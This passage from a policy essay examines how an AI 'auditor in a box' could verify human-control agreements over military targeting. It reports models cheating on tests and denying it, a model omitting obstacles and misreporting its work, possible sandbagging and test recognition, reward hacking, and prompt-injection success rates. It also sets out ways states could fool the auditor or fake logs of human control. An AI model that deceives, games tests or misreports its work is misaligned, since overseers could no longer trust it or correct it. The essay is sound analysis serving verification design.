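| Intelligence | Hints about which records to examine | Each state submits hints privately and gets nothing back |
| Action on its findings | The same | None that engineers can build |

The company that trains the model has the most subtle influence. The text and examples it selects for training shape what the model treats as human control, including what counts as a real chance to refuse a strike. An American company and a Chinese one might select different material without either intending to cheat. The states could reduce this effect, but not remove it, by writing their definition into the prompt and agreeing on labelled examples.

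A state that hosts an auditor's box faces the problem that Iraq had with the relays. If Gellman was right, the stations carried UNSCOM's pictures correctly while hidden antennas were used for spying, and neither UNSCOM nor the Iraqi technicians noticed. The box's sealed processor can prove which code it ran, but not what else is inside the cabinet. The host should therefore be able to take apart spare copies of the whole machine, including the power supply and the casing. The other state needs the same right, since the host might add equipment of its own. Maintenance visits need particular care, because the engineers in Iraq apparently did their spying during repairs.

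Whoever controls updates has the power that members used against Bustani. A state that can replace the model whenever it dislikes the answers doesn't need to corrupt it. Requiring both states to sign each update prevents this but lets either one block the repair of a security hole. A state that has learned to exploit the hole will want to delay the repair, and its refusal to sign will look like ordinary caution. The agreement could set a deadline after which an unrepaired box returns "undetermined" until both states sign. That would remove the advantage of delay, but it would also let either state stop the checks by inventing an objection.

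Funding is an easier problem for an AI intermediary. A few processors cost far less than a permanent inspectorate, and if both states paid in advance, neither could threaten to withhold its share. The larger expense would probably be testing, which has to continue as long as the intermediary is in use.

### Joint vetting

Rivals could examine an AI intermediary together before using it, as Open Skies members did with their cameras. Each state would receive the model and the code, test them at home and sign the fingerprint of the version it accepted. This would catch ordinary mistakes and crude tampering, and make it harder for a state to complain later about a system it had approved.

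Joint vetting can fail because a state may keep a useful discovery to itself. Suppose a flaw lets State A hide violations, and each state's testers independently have a 60 per cent chance of finding it. At least one team will find it 84 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. But State A's team has no reason to report it, so the chance of a report is only 60 per cent, the chance that State B's team finds the flaw. Such secrets were harder to keep about a camera's resolution, because everyone could see the same test bars on the same negative.

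Two more teams of testers from third countries, equally skilled and with no reason to stay silent, would raise the chance of a report to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent, if the teams search in different ways. Extra teams add very little if no known test can find the flaw, as might be the case with a well-hidden trained response. The states could also pay outsiders a reward for each flaw they found.

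### Five models from five countries

One suggestion is to run five models, made by auditing firms in five countries, and let the box release an answer only if a majority agrees. A single corrupted model could then neither clear a violator nor leak secret information. The models could also stay closed, so that a state could not practise against a copy at home.

A majority vote among several models would remove almost all the errors they make independently. In the earlier example, a model that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of honest explanations produced about six false alarms a year. If five such models vote and their mistakes are independent, the chance that three or more wrongly reject the same honest explanation is about one in 100,000, so the two states would see a false alarm about once in 160 years.

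The mistakes would not be independent, however. Developers in different countries train their models on much of the same public text, with similar methods, and sometimes on answers from one another's models. If half of that 1 per cent consists of errors that all five models share, voting still leaves about three false alarms a year. A misleading note that causes an error in one model may cause the same error in the others. All five would also read the same log, so using more models would not help if the log were false, just as using more laboratories does not help if a sample is contaminated.

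Voting gives less protection against corruption in borderline cases, which matter most. On a clear case, four honest models outvote one corrupted model. But if each honest model is independently as likely to vote yes as no on a borderline case, the four will split evenly in 6 of the 16 possible combinations, and the corrupted model will decide the result nearly two times in five. It could use those cases to favour its maker's government or to leak a little information.

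The two states would also have to agree on which countries' models to use. If each state trusted a different two of the five, the fifth model would decide every dispute, and its maker would come under great pressure from both states. The makers might also refuse to take part, since they would have to load valuable secret models onto a machine in another country.

A simpler version would follow ABACC. Each state would supply one model, and the box would release a YES or NO only if both models gave the same answer. Neither state could then be found in violation by its rival's model alone, or cleared by its own alone. But a state could train its model never to return a NO about that state, and the box would then return "undetermined" whenever the other model found a violation. The five-model vote avoids this deadlock, but it lets outsiders overrule one of the parties. The IAEA's Board made the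 same choice in September 2026, and the losing side called the result political.

Publishing how the models voted might answer some of the complaints that followed Douma, because a three-to-two result would show that the case was close. But it would also reveal more than a yes-or-no verdict does, since five votes can produce six different totals, which carry up to about 2.6 bits instead of one. The states could keep the totals sealed inside the box and let a small joint panel open them only after an appeal.

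### Evaluators inside AI companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to let third-party evaluators work inside them and committed his own company to doing so. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged the same month to match this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had already placed a researcher inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses.

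An embedded evaluator is more like the American inspectors who lived at Votkinsk than like a machine in a sealed box. Someone who spends months in a company hears what its engineers worry about and may learn of systems that no questionnaire covers. This helps with completeness, the part of verification that an AI intermediary does worst.

But companies' pledges of access are voluntary, so a company can withdraw access when it dislikes the findings, much as Iran did. Evaluators also depend on the company's staff for passwords, explanations and invitations to meetings, and may hesitate to offend them. Blix told the Arms Control Association that he wanted no "cozy relations" with Iraq. The evidence of evaluators' independence would be stronger if someone other than the company chose them and paid them for a fixed term, and if they could publish findings without the company's permission.

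Two rival armed forces would not accept each other's evaluators on these terms, because the evaluators would leave knowing their secrets. The developers of the auditor in a box describe a way to combine the two methods. An evaluator with wide access to a company works out which questions matter and turns one into a fixed check. The box runs this check every week and reports the result as a single bit. The evaluator returns occasionally to confirm that the check is still connected to the systems in use and to look for new questions.

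Under a delegation agreement, the visitors could come in pairs, one from each state, as managed access would allow. State A would show them how its declared command systems connect to the box and hide the rest. They would learn less than METR's researcher can learn at Anthropic. State B would have to rely on the box between visits, and State A could still refuse to let the visitors in.

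## Where does the comparison with arms control break down?

Joint vetting and paired visitors make a verifier harder to corrupt, but they only help if it has something definite to verify. Arms inspectors weigh plutonium, count silos and time shock waves. The most serious difference between the two fields is that a delegation agreement limits who makes a decision, which no instrument measures directly.

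### Who really decides?

Economists have studied a similar problem in organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's directors may have the right to reject a manager's project, but if they know little about it they usually approve it, which leaves the manager with the real authority.

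In their model, a superior has probability E of learning enough to judge the options herself, and her subordinate has probability e of doing the same. If she is informed, she picks the option she prefers. If only he is informed, she approves whatever he proposes, so he has real authority with probability (1 − E)e.

In the case of a targeting system, the officer is the superior and the system is the subordinate. An officer who approves 300 strikes an hour has 12 seconds for each. If that is enough time to assess one recommendation in 50 properly, and the system always has something to recommend, then E is 0.02 and e is 1. The system effectively makes 98 per cent of the decisions, which defeats the purpose of the agreement, even though the state has complied with its text by having a human sign every one.

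The officer may have a good reason to defer. In the model, some options are very bad, so a superior who knows nothing does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to choose for herself, provided their aims overlap. Telling officers to be more sceptical would achieve little if they lacked the time or information to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates. War brings both, so records from peacetime exercises probably overstate how much control humans would have in a real conflict.

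More time would not solve everything. In *Behavioural feasible set*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Park (2026) applies the same distinction to companies that take advice from AI. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even when managers still sign off on the decision. Similarly, an officer could study three proposed strikes for ten minutes without learning that the system had left out a fourth option, such as waiting.

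### Signs of human control, and how to fake them

A verifier would have to infer real authority from indirect signs. Logs could provide at least three such signs, but a state could fake all of them.

| What the log records | What would suggest real control | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | Officers spend longer on harder cases | Software delays the "approve" button |
| Share of recommendations overruled | Officers sometimes refuse | The system adds obviously bad recommendations for them to reject |
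| What the officer was shown | The screen displays evidence, doubts and alternatives | The alternatives are hopeless, or the evidence is on a page nobody opens |

Honest behaviour can also look bad. An officer who has studied a target for a week may need only seconds to approve the strike.

The share of proposals overruled is the hardest measure to interpret. *Rubber stamp errors*, an online forum post, points out that someone who almost never refuses a proposal may be powerless, or may be so powerful that subordinates propose only what she would accept. A targeting system trained on officers' past decisions might likewise learn to propose only targets they would approve.

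Logs can also show the same override rate whether human control is strong or weak. If one force's system is wrong 2 per cent of the time and its officers catch half of the errors, they overrule 1 per cent of its recommendations. If another force's system is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its officers catch a tenth of the errors, they also overrule 1 per cent, although human control is much weaker there.

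A verifier could tell these forces apart by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many the officers reject. Officers who notice only half of all errors have about a one in 5,000 chance of rejecting 18 or more out of 20, so a score of 18 would be good evidence about the officers tested. State A could still pick its best officers or warn them, unless the box chose the people and dates at random. State A would also have to let the box alter what its command system displayed, which it might refuse even in an exercise.

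A cruder solution, borrowed from arms control, is to limit something that can be counted. The early missile treaties counted silos because satellites could not count warheads. A delegation agreement could limit each officer to, for example, ten approvals per hour, or an average of six minutes each. Ordinary code could check this from the authorisation log, and the limit would reduce the overload that gives officers a reason to rubber-stamp.

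State A could cheat by signing with the keys of absent officers, so visitors would sometimes have to compare the duty roster with the people in the room. The rule also wouldn't prove that anybody had thought about a strike. It would be expensive too, since a force that approves 300 strikes an hour would need 30 officers. Armed forces adopt these systems largely for speed, and many commanders would object to the limit because it slows strikes down, which is also why it might work.

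### How honest are current models?

The other large difference is the measuring instrument. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. One of their examples is a neutron detector that distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. They see no equivalent for AI, because methods for examining a model's inner workings don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Somebody could miscalibrate or tamper with a neutron detector, but it has no aims of its own and can't notice that it is being tested.

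Recent models give some reason for concern on both points. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, put it more mildly, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it described its work to users. Jain also told the newspaper that the model did worse than the previous version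 on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the newspaper did not name these evaluations, so outsiders can't tell how serious the problem was.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the company's own safety report. On most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the new model performed about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An intermediary with this tendency might approve a log without mentioning that it could not read half the notes.

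GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes good test results harder to trust. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had already raised this problem about GPT-6 Astra. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes Apollo's conclusion that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. It also quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI later revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

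Some models do behave much better than others. In an OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the security company Gray Swan also found large differences when it measured how often models exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest in the test, and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. In OpenAI's test, however, GPT-6.2 Astra became worse at mentioning obstacles, so a government could not rely on one honesty score to choose an intermediary.

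An honest model can still be deceived by instructions hidden in the text it reads. When Gray Swan tested such attacks, they succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. This is a problem for the auditor in a box, which uses an open model so that both states can examine it.

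A model may also have a consistent bias that its users can't remove. Park compared versions of an open model before and after the training that gives it its developer's values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances warranted it. Two states might write their own definition of "a real chance to refuse" into the prompt and find that the model still applied the one it had learned in training. Park studied business decisions, so this is only an inference. The states could also retrain an open model themselves, an option that Park's experiments did not cover.

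Most of this evidence comes from AI agents that use tools to carry out long tasks and are often scored on the results. An intermediary would read records and give a one-word answer, without tools or memory. It would have fewer ways to misbehave and less obvious reason to do so, but nobody has shown that the problems would disappear.

The box could test the model better by copying State A's real log, changing one note from "the commander approved by telephone" to "nobody could reach the commander", and checking whether the model flagged the violation. If State B submitted invented logs instead, a model that detected they were tests could behave well only on those. An altered copy would be much harder to tell from a real case. It would also expose a model trained to pass any log containing a secret mark, because the copy would keep the mark. It would miss a mark that worked only when State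 A put it in the same note as the violation.

### Why similar models may fail together

Using several models reduces errors only if the models fail on different cases. Suppose each of two models misses 10 per cent of violations. If their errors are independent, both miss the same violation only 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 5.5 per cent of the time (0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). The second model then catches less than half of the violations the first one misses, instead of nine-tenths of them.

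Besides sharing training data, models from different developers may learn the same bad habits. If training rewards a model for passing a test, any developer's model may learn that cheating earns the reward. Habits can also spread through distillation, which means training a new model on an older one's answers. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2, so it evidently expects rivals to try it.

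Models have also shown shared tendencies in military simulations. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national decision-makers. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. A 2025 experiment with 12 newer models found similar risks, and better reasoning did not remove them.

None of these results measures how often two models misread the same military log. All five models in the British tests cheated, but Gray Swan's figures vary so widely that models clearly don't all behave alike. The two states could measure the overlap in errors themselves by giving every candidate the same marked records and counting the cases that several got wrong.

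The test-ban network combines different kinds of instruments, which works better than adding more of the same kind. Seismometers and xenon detectors go wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between two seismometers. An intermediary's answer would likewise be better supported if ordinary code, a tapped cable and human visitors all agreed with it.

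### Dual use, speed and pay

Andersson Sundén and colleagues name three more problems for AI inspectors. One is that AI has both civilian and military uses. The nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same processors can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability was dangerous, rather than check whether a substance was present.

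The contrast is less sharp than the sarin example suggests. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or a bomb, and chlorine, the probable weapon at Douma, also disinfects drinking water. Inspectors therefore have to find out how people use these materials. A delegation agreement also concerns use, since it may allow a program to recommend a strike but forbid the same program to launch one.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study of the INF Treaty which argues that permitted and restricted AI systems should be easier to tell apart. In a command system, engineers could do this by allowing only a separate, hand-operated device to send the launch signal. Inspectors could examine the device and its wiring without reading the targeting software, though they would also have to look for any path that bypasses the device.

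The pace of AI development is a harder problem. Andersson Sundén and his co-authors note that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 before the end of November. A model that checks a rule about who authorises a strike would probably become outdated much sooner than the rule itself. If two states needed a year to vet an intermediary, State A could use a newer model to write notes that fooled the intermediary. The states would have to schedule regular replacements and leave as much of the work as possible to simple code.

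The last problem is pay. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years and already loses experienced people as a result.

Two large military powers could afford to pay more. Twenty such engineers would cost between $10 million and $60 million a year. International organisations would find it harder to pay some employees over twenty times what others earn. A high salary wouldn't ensure that an engineer who hoped to join an AI company next year would be frank about the faults in its model.

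### When the parties are companies

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead in AI, a difference that Fujimoto and Benz take from a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Companies might therefore make their own delegation agreements. For example, two AI developers could agree that a person must approve every training run an AI system proposes.

Neither company would have spy satellites, and a photograph of a data centre would not show who had approved the work inside. They would have no Board of Governors to find a breach and no Security Council to punish one. They would also face commercial pressure to cheat. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 days before Anthropic was due to go public, although both companies had said it would make sense to pace development.

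Unlike nuclear powers, companies are subject to courts that can compel them. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Two companies could write an auditor, a right of access and a financial penalty into a contract, and a judge could order either company to produce its records. This makes an agreement between two American companies easier to enforce than one between Washington and Beijing, provided competition law allows it. An agreement between an American company and a Chinese one would lose much of this advantage, because neither government is likely to let a foreign court search its leading AI developer.

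### What a machine could do better

An AI intermediary could read far more than human inspectors can. Suppose State A's forces produce 10,000 records a week and a person needs five minutes to read one. One inspector can read 480 records in a 40-hour week, so if a single record shows a violation, the inspector has less than a 5 per cent chance of reading it. Reading all 10,000 would take 21 inspectors, all of whom would learn State A's secrets.

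For the weekly question about authorisation, the advantage of AI's ability to process many records is smaller than it looks. Ordinary code would match most of the records, and one person could read the remaining 290 or so that need judgement in three days. AI's speed would matter more for reading source code or reviewing what thousands of officers saw on their screens.

The states could also erase a model after its task, whereas a human inspector takes home whatever he remembers. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows why a host would value this. State A could even destroy the memory chips, which would be more convincing than a message confirming deletion. But erasing everything would also remove the material needed for an appeal, so State A would have to keep an encrypted copy of what the model had read, with a fingerprint in the box to show that nobody had changed it. Erasure can't recover secrets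 that have already leaked through the machine's answers or power use.

### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Scholars disagree about how much this history applies to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The critics she cites object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop much of it, that it changes quickly, and that governments don't agree on its dangers as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the idea.

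Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. It also offers warnings, such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to place dangerous nuclear work under an international body. One study in her review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Rivals may see an intermediary built by the leading AI power in the same way.

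This defence is sensible, but it only gives a designer reason to study the IAEA. It doesn't show that any of the agency's methods would work on AI. The review also can't show how many scholars find the comparison useless, because Hatz included only works that draw on nuclear history to discuss AI.

Other researchers look for arms control methods to borrow. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools one by one for use on AI. Baker goes further and argues that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty could be made no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. That would require developing, in advance, secure and affordable ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets, and a limited early system that governments could expand when they had the political will.

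Baker's case is the most encouraging of these, but it concerns training large models on thousands of specialised chips, and counting chips would do little to verify who approves a strike.

Fujimoto and Benz also rely on the nuclear comparison, but they conclude that arms control in its present state is not ready for military AI. They suggest that it may be too early for formal limits and point to confidence-building measures, in which countries tell each other about their military AI work without agreeing to restrict it.
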